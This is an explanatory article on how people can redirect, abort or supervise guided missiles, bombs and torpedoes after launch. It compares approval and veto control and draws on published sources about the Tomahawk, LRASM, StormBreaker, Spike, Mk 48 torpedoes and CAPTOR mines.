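# Human override of weapons that can be retargeted in flight and home on their own sensors

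## What are these weapons, and what does it mean to override one?

A guided weapon is a missile, torpedo, bomb or drone that corrects its own course after launch. Some also have a *datalink*, a radio, satellite, wire or fibre connection through which an operator can send a new target or call off the attack while the weapon is on its way. Many of these steer the final approach using a *seeker*, the sensor and software that find and follow the target. A person has chosen the target, but software steers the weapon, which may cover the last stretch with no one watching. An *override* is a human act that changes or stops what the weapon would otherwise do.

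Weapons could home on targets before people could override them in flight. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes Germany's Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A crew that fired it at the wrong ship could not redirect or stop it. The same had been true of every projectile since the sling and stone. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people could redirect or abort a projectile in flight only once precision weapons had communications links.

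### A missile in a shipping lane

Suppose that the commander of a coastal missile battery has orders to attack an enemy frigate 180 kilometres away. The frigate is moving along a busy shipping lane, among container ships, tankers and a ferry. The missile is subsonic and flies at about 900 kilometres an hour, so it will be in the air for twelve minutes. (The case and its figures are invented.)

The attack begins with *target selection*. A radar or patrol aircraft reports a contact, the crew identifies it as the frigate, and the commander decides to attack it. Computers may already have done much of the work of finding contacts, tracking them and ranking them for attention, but the commander still chooses which ship to attack.

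At *launch*, the missile's seeker may already be following the target, which is called *lock-on before launch*. With *lock-on after launch*, the missile flies towards a point and switches its seeker on later, usually because the target is beyond the seeker's range. At 180 kilometres the battery has to use lock-on after launch, so the missile leaves with only a position for the frigate and a prediction of its movement. Crews then rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is inside the seeker's "acquisition basket" when the seeker comes on. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, uses that term. This approach is reasonably likely to work on an empty sea, but much less likely to work in a shipping lane.

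During *midcourse flight*, the prediction of the target's position becomes less accurate. A frigate making 20 knots covers more than seven kilometres in twelve minutes. If it turns just after launch, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 170 square kilometres by the time the missile arrives, and that circle may also contain merchant ships. If the missile has a datalink, the operator can send it corrections. Operators cannot correct or recall a *fire-and-forget* missile after launch.

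Six minutes into the weapon's flight, the patrol aircraft reports that the frigate has drawn close to the ferry and that a second enemy warship is in open water nearby. The commander picks the second warship, and the operator sends its position to the weapon. Sending a new target or aim point after launch is called *in-flight retargeting*. Here it spares the ferry, but it is also a new decision to attack, which the commander has had only minutes to check.

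Then the seeker switches on and the *terminal phase* begins. This is the last part of the approach, when the missile steers by its own sensor. At this speed the final ten kilometres take forty seconds. The seeker's target recognition increasingly relies on models trained on examples. If it has picked up a tanker instead of the warship, someone has to notice and act within those forty seconds, before *impact*.

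### Who chose the target

The missile in the example is a *semi-autonomous weapon*, meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both may carry the same sensor and explosive, but they differ in what the person knew and decided before releasing the weapon.

It takes little hardware to move a weapon from one category to the other, as an American missile of the 1980s shows. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile flew along a bearing towards an enemy ship, much like the missile in the shipping lane. If it found nothing at the end of its flight, it used radar to search the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. In the shipping lane, it would have searched among the tankers. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous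 Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, classes the missile as autonomous because of this search. He adds that it was never used in combat and is no longer in service.

Weapons that search or wait over an area in this way are *loitering munitions*. They differ from ordinary homing missiles more in endurance than in intelligence, as Scharre and Horowitz show by comparing two weapons that attack radars. The Israeli Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours and search a wide area. The American HARM missile flies for only about four and a half minutes, so its crew must know of a target radar before firing or the missile will be wasted. A loitering munition is not necessarily autonomous. Many now on sale have a datalink and require an operator to approve each strike.

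*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2019) distinguishes autonomous weapons from others by what the user knows. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack, because something in the surroundings will trigger it. With other weapons, the user chooses the target, time and place at launch, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) also treats this ignorance as the core problem. The distinction is sound, but it is somewhat harder to apply to the frigate case. The commander chose a ship, but whether the missile attacks that ship twelve minutes later depends on where it and the ships near it have gone, and on whether anyone can still send a correction.

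A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, is a more borderline case. Operators had sent the drone to the site, and its software then reportedly picked the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks, according to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation. That account is based on Ukrainian officials, specialists and recovered wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it.

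### Approval, veto and the loop

Suppose the battery's missile can transmit what its seeker has found. Its designers could have it attack only if the operator says yes (*approval control*), or attack unless the operator says no in time (*veto control*). The two may look much alike on the screen while the link works and the operator is alert. But if no answer comes, because the link has dropped or the operator is busy with another contact, a missile under approval control breaks off, while one under veto control hits the ship.

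Most public discussion uses a different vocabulary, in which a human is *in*, *on* or *out of the loop*. Scharre and Horowitz apply the three phrases to the selection of targets:

- In the loop: a person has decided which specific targets the weapon will attack.
- On the loop: the weapon selects its targets, while a person monitors it and can halt it.
- Out of the loop: the weapon selects its targets and nobody can step in.

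The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" to the American categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. By this definition a fire-and-forget missile has a human in the loop, although nobody can intervene after launch. Work defines the phrase differently, saying that a weapon with a human in the loop performs a step and then waits for a person to act before it continues. A fire-and-forget missile does not do this. "In the loop" can therefore mean either that a person chose the target or that the weapon will stop and wait for a person, and the difference matters greatly for override. "Approval control" and "veto control" are safer terms because they describe what happens at the moment of attack.

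The same hardware can also run under either kind of control. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone carries out the mission. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That is approval control, which an army could reverse by changing settings and procedure. Under American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, targeting as a whole is expected to shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical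 operational decisions.

Veto control has its longest record in air defence. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with systems, in service or in development, that can fire on incoming missiles or aircraft by themselves under human supervision. Their operators may be too slow to prevent a first wrong shot, but they can shut the system down before the next one, and they work close enough to do it by hand. The missile in the shipping lane makes only one attack, so a late veto prevents nothing, and no one is close enough to shut it down by hand.

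### The forms of override

Override covers several acts, and a given weapon may allow only some of them. *Withholding approval* means not approving an attack that needs approval to proceed. *Aborting* ends the attack, for instance by making the missile destroy itself or come down in the sea. *Diverting* sends the missile away from its target without giving it a new one, while *retargeting* gives it a new target. *Disarming* keeps the warhead from detonating, but the missile may still hit its target with its full weight and remaining fuel.

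The table shows all the commands that a design could allow at each point in the example. Many missiles with a datalink accept only some of them.

| Stage | Missile with a working datalink | Fire-and-forget missile |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Withhold approval, or choose another target | The same |
| Launch | Withhold approval until the missile leaves | The same |
| Midcourse flight | Abort, divert, retarget or disarm | Nothing |
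| Change of target | Withhold approval of the new target; abort, divert or disarm | Nothing; no change is possible |
| Seeker on, terminal phase | Abort or disarm; withhold approval if the missile waits for it; divert or retarget only early on | Nothing |
| Impact | Nothing | Nothing |

The options that keep the missile useful tend to disappear first. To retarget it, someone must find and check another ship, and the missile must have room to turn towards that ship. Diverting becomes riskier once the seeker is on, because a missile that turns away from one ship in a crowded lane may pick up another. Aborting and disarming need no new target and can in principle remain available longest.

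Limits that people set beforehand can also stop some attacks. Under the Department of Defense directive, a weapon that cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or obtain more input from an operator. Such a limit might bring the missile down short of the lane if it strayed, but that would not be an override, because nobody would be deciding anything at that moment. A limit on time and area also will not prevent an attack on the wrong ship if that ship is inside the intended area.

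### What every override needs

The ICRC says a supervisor needs three things to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link or physical controls. For a weapon already in flight, the mechanism has to be a communication link. A fourth requirement is that the supervisor has the authority to stop the attack and is ready to use it. An override fails if any of the four is missing. The following sections apply these requirements to cruise missiles, torpedoes and drones.

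An override requires a working link to carry the command to the missile, and the missile has to be able to carry it out. Designers sometimes leave the link out on purpose. The United States developed and tested a small loitering weapon called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers, but defence officials worried that it would attack the wrong things as its search grew longer or wider. Work writes that a datalink could have solved the problem, but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. The weapon never entered service.

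The operator needs *information that shows the error*. Even with a perfect link, an operator won't know about the ferry if the screen shows only the frigate's predicted track. That information may have to come from another source, such as the patrol aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz note that cruise missiles can fly for several hours, and that the people controlling a weapon with a long flight may not have a detailed, current picture of the target just before impact.

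An override can work only if the error comes to light early enough for a person to understand it, decide, and get a command to the missile while it can still respond. Some weapons don't leave enough time. Work gives the example of an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each submunition finds its own target within seconds, and supervising them would take 40 operators. Work concludes that live supervision should be optional once a person has deliberately begun a lawful attack. The ICRC takes the opposite view for autonomous weapons. It calls supervision and the ability to deactivate them an absolute minimum, though it adds that even these would not solve every problem.

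An override needs a person with the authority and readiness to act. The ICRC warns that supervisors may be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss evidence against it, and to a "moral buffer", the distance that a machine can put between people and the consequences of their actions. Authority is a separate problem. In the shipping lane, the aircraft's crew may be the first to see that the missile is heading for the ferry, but they can't control it. The operator at the battery can, but may need permission from the commander who ordered the strike, and by then the missile has forty seconds left to fly.

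## How can a cruise missile be redirected or stopped after launch?

Crews that fired American Tomahawk cruise missiles in the 1991 Gulf War could not stop or redirect them once they had left the ship or submarine. Each missile flew a planned route to a fixed target on land. The version that entered the US fleet in 2004 has a two-way satellite link, through which a controller can give it a new target in flight. Engineers who worked on the change have published a good deal about it, so the Tomahawk is a better example than most weapons of how much control a link provides.

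### Why the US Navy added a link

By the 1990s the Tomahawk, originally a nuclear weapon, carried conventional warheads in wars where a target could lose its importance between launch and impact, perhaps because another missile had already destroyed it. In *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management* (1995), LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the Navy on the programme, described how people might manage the missiles in flight. In the planned upgrade, missiles would report their own condition and any damage visible at the target. The Tomahawk Strike Coordinator, or someone acting for that officer, could then "flex" a missile, or divert it to an alternate target.

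The main purpose of redirecting missiles was to avoid wasting them and to keep important targets covered. The coordinator could divert a missile to replace one that had failed, or send later missiles elsewhere if the first had already destroyed the building. The laboratory's prototype software ranked these options by simple rules, such as diverting a missile already in the air rather than launching a backup. Another program estimated the chance of hitting particular buildings, which planners could use to limit damage to neighbouring ones. But the prototype did not check for signs that a missile was about to hit something nobody had meant to attack.

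The coordinator's display showed a missile in green if it had reported normally and in blue if it had reached its target. Yellow and red marked departures from the plan, such as a failed missile. The coordinator had nothing to do while everything stayed green or blue. A missile in perfect working order would have appeared in green even if civilians had just entered the building it was heading for.

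LoPresto and colleagues considered how much control over diverting missiles to give software. Under positive control, the software recommended a diversion and waited for the coordinator's approval. Under passive control, it would carry out its top recommendation unless the coordinator overruled it. They thought passive control might suit a missile close to the *branch point*, where the routes to two targets divide, because it would soon be too late to divert. A fully automatic mode would reassign missiles without human involvement.

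Positive and passive control are approval and veto control applied to a change of target, where silence has a different result. If the coordinator is too busy to respond under positive control, the missile continues to the target that people originally gave it. Under passive control, it goes to a target that the software picked from a list of prepared alternates.

While the Navy was still designing the new Tomahawk, Cummings and Guerlain studied how its controllers would choose a missile for a target that appeared during a strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, they wrote that the missile would need a layer of human control "where none previously existed". The Navy expected that a single strike might involve as many as 128 missiles, too many for a person to check one by one for fuel and the right warhead, so Cummings and Guerlain had software do the checking. The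 software was a prototype tested with simulated missiles.

The designers were much more cautious about automating the final choice among the missiles that qualified. A controller might know that intelligence officers expected another target to appear soon, or that the link to one missile was getting worse, and software might be unable to account for either. After an experiment that pointed to automation bias, the designers kept automation of retargeting decisions to a minimum.

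### What the missile sends back and what it accepts

The new missile, the Tactical Tomahawk or Block IV, became operational in September 2004. Druce, Grebe and Brewer write in *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (2018) that it can receive several types of message that change its mission in flight. According to *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Naval Air Systems Command, a controller can switch the missile to any of 15 alternate targets programmed before launch, or send it the GPS coordinates of a new one. It can also circle over an area until a target appears. Its maker, RTX, claims in *Modern, mature, powerful* that it can do this for hours.

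Planners can study the 15 alternate targets before launch and find out what is next to each one, but coordinates sent in flight may be for a place that nobody had looked at an hour earlier. The missile will accept the new coordinates whether or not anyone has studied the location, so any check that the target is lawful and correctly identified has to happen before an operator sends them.

The missile also sends back messages about its own condition and images from an onboard camera. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a Tomahawk from the destroyer USS Gridley took a photograph, sent it to a fleet headquarters and then circled to wait for instructions. A photograph taken while the missile is circling can help a controller decide where to send it. One taken just before impact comes too late to redirect that missile, but it may show that the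 missiles behind it should go somewhere else. The 1995 plan used images in this second way, to judge damage from single frames.

Neither NAVAIR's list of the Tomahawk's capabilities nor the U.S. Navy's fact file, *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021), includes an order to abort. Since the missile accepts any GPS coordinates, a controller could presumably send it to an empty stretch of sea, but neither fact sheet describes this. More detail exists but is classified. In *User-Centered Design*, Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012) analysed the work of the sailors who operate the missile's control system on ships and submarines. Their chart of the sailors' tasks includes "Maintain positive control of weapons" and a separate task for the period after launch, but for security reasons they do not explain what either involves.

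### Who gives the order, and how late

The person who spots a new target often cannot redirect the missile. Druce and colleagues describe a test flight in autumn 2006 in which the Navy redirected a Tomahawk using target information from Joint Terminal Attack Controllers, troops trained to direct air strikes from the ground. The missile's controllers can be much farther away. The Gridley test was meant to show that strike controllers at several fleet headquarters could control and redirect multiple missiles at once.

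According to *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), maritime commanders plan and modify missions through a planning centre ashore or afloat, and operators employ the missile through a separate control system. Sometimes the operator has little to decide. In an example from Cummings and Guerlain, a superior orders a particular missile onto a particular target, and the operator only enters the commands.

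Spreading the work like this helps with override because more people can notice a mistake, but it also adds steps. A warning might have to go from an aircraft to a headquarters, then to whoever has the authority to change the target, and then through a satellite to the missile.

The public documents do not state how late in its flight the current missile can still be redirected. The missile needs enough fuel to reach the new target, and it can switch to a prepared alternate only before it passes the branch point. Early in a long flight, there may be plenty of time. The Navy gives the Block IV a range of 1,600 kilometres, which takes nearly two hours to fly at 880 kilometres an hour, and circling can add more time. By the final approach, much of the scope for a change is gone.

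The current version, Block V, which the Navy began to receive in 2021, can still be retargeted in flight. Seapower reported that in tests before then, missiles switched targets in mid-flight using a new communications system.

### Hitting a ship with and without a seeker

Unlike a building, a ship will probably have moved from its original coordinates by the time a missile arrives. On January 27, 2015, the Navy used an unmodified Block IV Tomahawk to hit a moving ship target. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) reported that the destroyer USS Kidd launched the missile on a planned mission. A surveillance aircraft then sent target information to a control facility at China Lake, California, which passed updates to the missile. Druce and colleagues explain that the facility supplied aim points along a course to intercept the ship.

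People and sensors elsewhere tracked the target and directed the missile, so it did not have to pick out a ship itself. In later exercises, the Navy moved the control equipment from China Lake onto one destroyer in 2015 and two in 2016 to see how crews would use it at sea.

People stay involved until late in the flight because the missile cannot follow the ship without their updates. If the aircraft is tracking the wrong vessel, the updates will guide the missile to that vessel. If the updates stop, the ship can sail away from the last aim point.

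The Maritime Strike Tomahawk, or Block Va, adds a seeker that can find the ship. The Navy directed work on such a version in 2012, but it did not go ahead then. According to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*, the current version reached early operational capability on surface warships between July and September 2025, with initial operational capability planned for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. NAVAIR still listed it among future capabilities in December 2025, possibly because it was using a different milestone. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2024 the Navy did no operational tests of the seeker version and had not yet written requirements for it.

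The seeker version is built on Block V, so it presumably keeps that missile's ability to take new targets in flight. The most important questions for the terminal phase are whether the missile reports which ship its seeker has selected and whether a controller could reject that selection, but DOT&E and NAVAIR do not answer them.

### Other missiles, other arrangements

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), launched from American bombers and carrier aircraft, relies more heavily on its own sensors. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it flies to an initial point by GPS, then uses those sensors to locate the target, identify it and steer towards it. Before launch, people still have to detect and identify the target, obtain clearance under the rules of engagement and plan the mission, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy F-35C Completes First LRASM Flight Tests for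 Long-Range Anti-Ship Strike*. In the terminal phase, however, the missile needs less continuous outside support. Experts disagree about whether that makes it semi-autonomous or autonomous.

LRASM's maker, Lockheed Martin, lists a datalink among the missile's features, and the next version, C-3, is to have communications that reach beyond the line of sight. The Navy was aiming for an early operational capability with C-3 by September 2026. A longer link would let people communicate with the missile when it is far from its launch aircraft. DOT&E does not specify which orders the link will carry, or whether the missile will send back data from its sensors. In March 2025 the Navy fired seven LRASMs at a moving target in one test, but the detailed results are going into a classified report.

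StormBreaker, also called the Small Diameter Bomb II, is a 250-pound American bomb that glides to its target on folding wings. According to DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, a data link allows target updates, retargeting, tracking and, if necessary, an abort after release. Either the unit that dropped the bomb or a controller on the ground can use the link. The person overriding the bomb could therefore be looking directly at the target, which staff at a fleet headquarters usually cannot do.

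How much there is to supervise also depends on how the crew uses the bomb. In its three main modes of attack, StormBreaker uses its own radar and infrared sensors, homes on a laser spot, or flies to coordinates. A person who keeps a laser on a vehicle is pointing out the target throughout, but in the radar and infrared mode, the bomb's own sensors have to find it.

An abort command is useful only if the crew can get the link to work, which has sometimes been difficult with StormBreaker. DOT&E reported that operational users struggled to use the bomb's full network functions from the F/A-18E/F fighter. Loading the cryptographic keys that the link requires remained cumbersome and error-prone, although squadrons could by then load the correct ones consistently. A test attempted in August 2024 failed even without jamming, because of bad weather and incompatible networks on two participating aircraft.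 The Navy has since declared the bomb operational on that fighter, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Declares Initial Operational Capability for SDB II on Super Hornet*.

Spike NLOS, from the Israeli company Rafael, is a smaller missile with a shorter range, and it gives the operator a much larger part in the final approach. A camera in its nose sends pictures back over a datalink. Rafael advertises that the operator can choose a target after launch, switch to another one or break off the attack. Of the weapons compared here, it is the one most clearly described in public as letting a person watch what the seeker is aimed at. However, the camera may show a truck clearly without showing who is inside or what is about to come round the corner.

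Rafael unveiled the Sea Breaker in 2021. The missile is designed to attack ships and land targets up to 300 kilometres away, and it combines automatic target recognition with a datalink. The company advertises real-time human decision-making and the ability to abort in mid-flight. That could describe either approval control or veto control over the target the missile has recognised.

The older Tomahawk had no link through which anyone could change its target after launch. In 1995 the U.S. Navy was planning to fit some of these missiles with a system for reporting their position, which might have let a controller track a missile but not redirect or stop it. The Navy has since retired this version. The newer Naval Strike Missile may also lack such a link. DOT&E reports that it needs no support from the firing unit after launch, which makes it fire-and-forget for the crew, but it could still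 have a link.

The table compares the arrangements as official and makers' descriptions present them. "Not public" means that those descriptions do not settle the point.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | What a person can change after launch | What the operator sees | Last point at which a person can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Tomahawk | Commanders and planners, before launch | Nothing | At most the missile's position | Launch |
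| Tomahawk Block IV and V, land attack | Commanders and planners, before launch or in flight | The target; the missile can also circle and wait | Status messages and still images | In flight; exact limit not public |
| Maritime Strike Tomahawk | People choose the ship, and the seeker has to find it | Probably the target, as with other Block V missiles; control over the seeker's choice not public | Not public | Not public |
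| LRASM | People choose before launch, and the missile's sensors locate and identify the ship | Has a datalink; the orders it carries are not public | Not public | Certainly launch; anything later not public |
| StormBreaker | Aircrew or a ground controller | Update the target, retarget or abort | The bomb's track; whether it shows the seeker's choice is not public | In flight; exact limit not public |
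| Spike NLOS | Operator, before or after launch | Switch target or break off | Video from the missile's camera | During the final approach; exact limit not public |
| Sea Breaker | People assign the mission; how they share the final choice with automatic recognition is not public | Tactical updates and abort | Not public in detail | In flight; exact limit not public |

### Why new coordinates are not supervision

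When a Tomahawk attacks a building, its coordinates nearly determine what it will hit, because the building doesn't move, though the people inside may change. A controller who can change the coordinates so has a great deal of control. Against ships, a missile with a seeker uses the coordinates mainly as a starting point for its search, and the seeker then has to find the right ship among whatever is there. The same retargeting command therefore gives a person less control over the Maritime Strike Tomahawk than over the land-attack version, even if the link is just as good.

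The operator's screen may not show that the seeker has picked the wrong ship. In the shipping-lane example, the operator sends the second warship's position and the missile confirms receipt. The screen might then show the missile in good condition, on course and assigned to the right target, even while the seeker was following a tanker two kilometres away. To notice the error, the operator would need the seeker's picture, or at least the position of the ship it had picked. Correcting it would also require a command that the missile could still carry out at that stage.

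An abort command is not enough on its own, because an operator who cannot see the chosen target has no particular reason to use it. A StormBreaker ground controller who is watching the target can abort the attack directly, but far out at sea there may be nobody near enough to do that.

Designers do without a live picture partly because it needs a link that works until the last seconds, when an enemy has strong reason to disrupt it. Army Recognition counts LRASM's lower need for support in the terminal phase as a significant advantage for this reason. A live picture also needs people to watch it. If a strike of 128 missiles, the number the Navy had in mind for the Tactical Tomahawk, arrived over ten minutes and each missile needed forty seconds of attention, there would be about 85 minutes of video to watch. The Navy would need at least nine people watching without a pause, and more if the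 missiles arrived together.

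## How is a torpedo supervised after launch?

By about 1960, submarine crews could steer some torpedoes after launch through a wire that unspooled as the torpedo ran. The US Navy did not have a Tomahawk missile that could be redirected in flight until more than forty years later. Heavyweight torpedoes, the large kind that submarines fire at ships and other submarines, still use a wire or an optical fibre because radio hardly travels through seawater.

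### Homing before wires

The homing torpedoes used in combat in the Second World War had no guidance wire. Germany's Zaunkönig and the American Mk 24 "Fido" both steered towards propeller noise, and aircraft began dropping Fido on German U-boats in May 1943, as Work recounts. Older torpedoes had kept to a set depth and a course held by a gyroscope. A homing torpedo steers itself once it has acquired a target, and it can follow a submarine up and down as well as sideways. According to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of these wartime weapons, the US Navy has brought only one new torpedo without homing into service since 1944.

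That exception, the Mark 45, had a nuclear warhead, which the submarine's crew had to set off by sending a signal along a wire. This was a strict form of approval control, because the warhead could not be set off if the wire broke.

Crews without a wire had to give all their instructions before the torpedo left. The American Mark 35, built between 1949 and 1952, received its final settings through a cable that was cut at launch. According to NavWeaps, a naval reference site, these settings were the course and distance to run before searching, the upper and lower depths of the search, and whether to circle left or right. The Mark 37 replaced it in 1960, and one version had a guidance wire.

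### What passes along the wire

All classes of American submarine now carry the Mk 48 torpedo, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 48* (2023). It weighs about 1.7 tonnes, including nearly 300 kilograms of explosive. Before firing it, the crew estimate where the target is and how it is moving. This estimate is called a "targeting solution". They can produce it through target motion analysis, which tracks how the direction of the target's sound changes over time.

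After launch, the crew keep refining the estimate and send updates down the wire, while the torpedo sends data back. *MK 48 In-Service Support Equipment*, an older brochure from the US Navy's Naval Sea Systems Command, describes this exchange but does not specify what data the torpedo returns. The data might cover only the torpedo's position and condition, or might also show which sound its sonar is following. The crew would need to know which sound it is following to tell that it was homing on the wrong ship, just as a missile's operators would need to know what its seeker is following.

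A major reason for the wire is the submarine's own sonar, which is sensitive and lets an operator steer the torpedo past decoys, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *MK 48*. Lockheed Martin's *5 Fast Facts About the MK 48 Heavyweight Torpedo* (2025) describes operators updating the target and adjusting the path in real time, which amounts to retargeting and diverting. Neither Lockheed Martin nor NAVSEA lists a command to shut the torpedo down. A crew could presumably steer it away from a ship, but the torpedo's sonar might then detect that ship again, or another one.

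In the FAS account, the crew first guide the torpedo by wire, then the wire is severed and the torpedo's sonar takes over for the final attack. Nuclear Companion's *Mark 48 Torpedo* describes a design that travels fast under wire guidance, then slows down to home effectively.

The handover may be less clear-cut than this suggests, because the crew can still be connected when homing begins. NAVSEA describes the wire as long enough for the torpedo's whole operating range. By the time homing begins, the torpedo's software is discarding sonar contacts it classes as false and ranking the rest. The torpedo's sonar is also much closer to the target than the submarine's, so it may receive a clearer signal. If the crew and the software identify different contacts as the frigate, the crew may be wrong.

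Britain's Spearfish also follows either commands through its link or its own sonar, according to Defence Today's *Royal Navy Successfully Tests Next Generation Spearfish Torpedo*. Janes' *UK declares IOC for Spearfish Mod 1 heavyweight torpedo* reported that the latest version, Mod 1, replaces the copper and cadmium wire with an optical fibre, which shortens the delay in passing data between submarine and torpedo. By July 2024 the Royal Navy had fired it from both Astute- and Vanguard-class submarines (Royal Navy, 2024).

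The Royal Navy presents the fibre as a way to improve accuracy and lethality. As with the Tomahawk's satellite link, the ability to prevent a mistaken attack is a by-product. The shorter delay probably matters less for override than it would in a missile, because a torpedo at 52 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second, while a subsonic missile travels 250.

### When the wire breaks

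Lockheed Martin states that the Mk 48 switches to fully autonomous homing if the wire is cut or lost. The crew therefore have veto control, meaning that the attack goes ahead unless they stop or divert it, and they can no longer do so once the wire breaks. The Mark 45 would have failed to explode in the same situation.

If the wire breaks when the torpedo is already following the right ship, the loss may change nothing. If the torpedo has not found a target yet, it has to search from the crew's last estimate of the target's position, which gets less accurate as the target moves.

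Crews may also fire earlier because they have a wire. NAVSEA's brochure advertises that wire guidance, combined with the torpedo's active search, "allows instant attack with minimal target solution". A crew under threat can fire on a rough estimate and improve it while the torpedo runs. This is sensible if the wire holds, but if it breaks in the first minute, the torpedo searches for a target using an estimate the crew had meant to correct. A crew that expected no wire might have waited for a better estimate, or not fired.

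"Fully autonomous homing" does not by itself make the Mk 48 an autonomous weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) left guided munitions out of its 2017 survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, mainly because there were too many to cover. It also doubted that they belonged, since people assign the targets in advance and the munitions use autonomy only to reach, track and attack them. That description fits a torpedo that loses its wire on an empty sea with one frigate in front of it. In a shipping lane, the crew's choice of the frigate may have little influence on which of several ships the torpedo finds.

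### Limits that hold without a wire

The settings that a crew make before launch still apply after the guidance wire breaks. The Mk 48's "presets" include safety features that protect the submarine from its own torpedo, according to DOT&E's *Mk 48 Torpedo Modifications*. A torpedo circling in search of a ship may come across the submarine that fired it. Recent software made these features more intuitive for operators. As a further safeguard, the warhead will not arm until a series of events has taken place after launch.

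DOT&E does not publish the full list of presets, but the Mark 35's settings show what such limits can do. The initial run keeps the torpedo from searching close to the submarine that fired it, and protects any ship the torpedo passes before it starts to search. Depth limits are most useful when the target is a submarine, because a ceiling set well below the surface can keep the torpedo away from ships' hulls. They help little when the target is a frigate, because a tanker next to it is also at the surface.

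A torpedo that finds no target stops when its fuel runs out, but one that misses may have enough left to attack again. The 1907 Hague convention on mines forbids torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their mark. In 1907, a torpedo that missed ran on until it stopped. The Mk 48 can turn round and attack several more times, according to the Royal Australian Navy's *Mark 48*. After a miss, a crew with a working wire has another chance to intervene. Without the wire, nobody supervises the new approach, and in crowded water the torpedo could approach a different ship.

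Limits set in advance are dependable because they do not need a link. But the published limits mostly protect the firing submarine and do little for a merchant ship inside the search area.

### Torpedoes that nobody can call back

Aircraft carry lightweight torpedoes, which generally weigh less than 1,000 pounds, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Six*. Like Fido, they have no wire back to the aircraft, so the crew can't control one after releasing it. What it does then depends on where they dropped it, what limits they set and what its sonar finds. Navies designed these torpedoes to hunt submarines, so they are less dangerous to merchant ships than the lack of control suggests, especially if a depth ceiling keeps the search well below the surface, but a friendly or neutral submarine in the same water has no such protection.

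A mine that releases a torpedo removes people from the attack much earlier. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, sat anchored in deep water with a torpedo inside. Its sonar ignored surface ships and listened for hostile submarines. When it detected one, the mine released the torpedo, which homed in by itself. Work classes CAPTOR as an autonomous weapon, while SIPRI lists torpedo mines among the guided munitions whose targets people assign in advance. Work's classification seems right, because the people who laid a CAPTOR chose a place and a type of target but not a particular submarine, which might not arrive for months.

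Work judges the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low because friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and there were no civilian objects under the water. The second reason has weakened. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes civilian underwater vehicles already used for surveys, inspection and repairs. Many sound nothing like a submarine, so CAPTOR might well have ignored them. But it could only compare sounds with the signatures that people had loaded before laying it, and UNIDIR notes that nobody updated these afterwards.

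The war may also end while a weapon left waiting for a long time is still active, and better recognition cannot solve that problem. UNIDIR points out that the 1907 convention requires free-floating mines to become harmless within an hour but sets no such limit on the active life of anchored ones. It suggests that CAPTOR may have attracted little concern about human control because it stayed in one place. But the torpedo inside it was mobile, and anchoring the weapon did not make an attack easier to call off.

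### More time than a missile, but less to see

The Royal Australian Navy lists the Mk 48 torpedo's speed as 52 kilometres an hour and its range as 8 kilometres, though the real figures are probably higher. At the listed speed, a full run takes about nine minutes, whereas a subsonic missile covers the same distance in roughly half a minute. A torpedo crew can therefore still notice a change, discuss it and send a correction after a missile's operator would have run out of time.

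The crew have longer to send corrections, but they also need to send more of them because the target is moving. In nine minutes a frigate making 20 knots travels more than five and a half kilometres, which is most of the distance the torpedo has covered.

The chain of command is much shorter than a Tomahawk's. The sonar operators, the person controlling the torpedo and the commander are all aboard the same submarine, so nobody has to pass a warning through a distant headquarters. But a warning from outside may not reach them. A patrol aircraft may see a ferry close to the frigate, but communicating with a submerged vessel is difficult, and submarines often avoid communication to stay hidden. UNIDIR describes this as a paradox of autonomy at sea, because the silence that protects a weapon or vessel from an enemy also prevents its own side from changing the mission.

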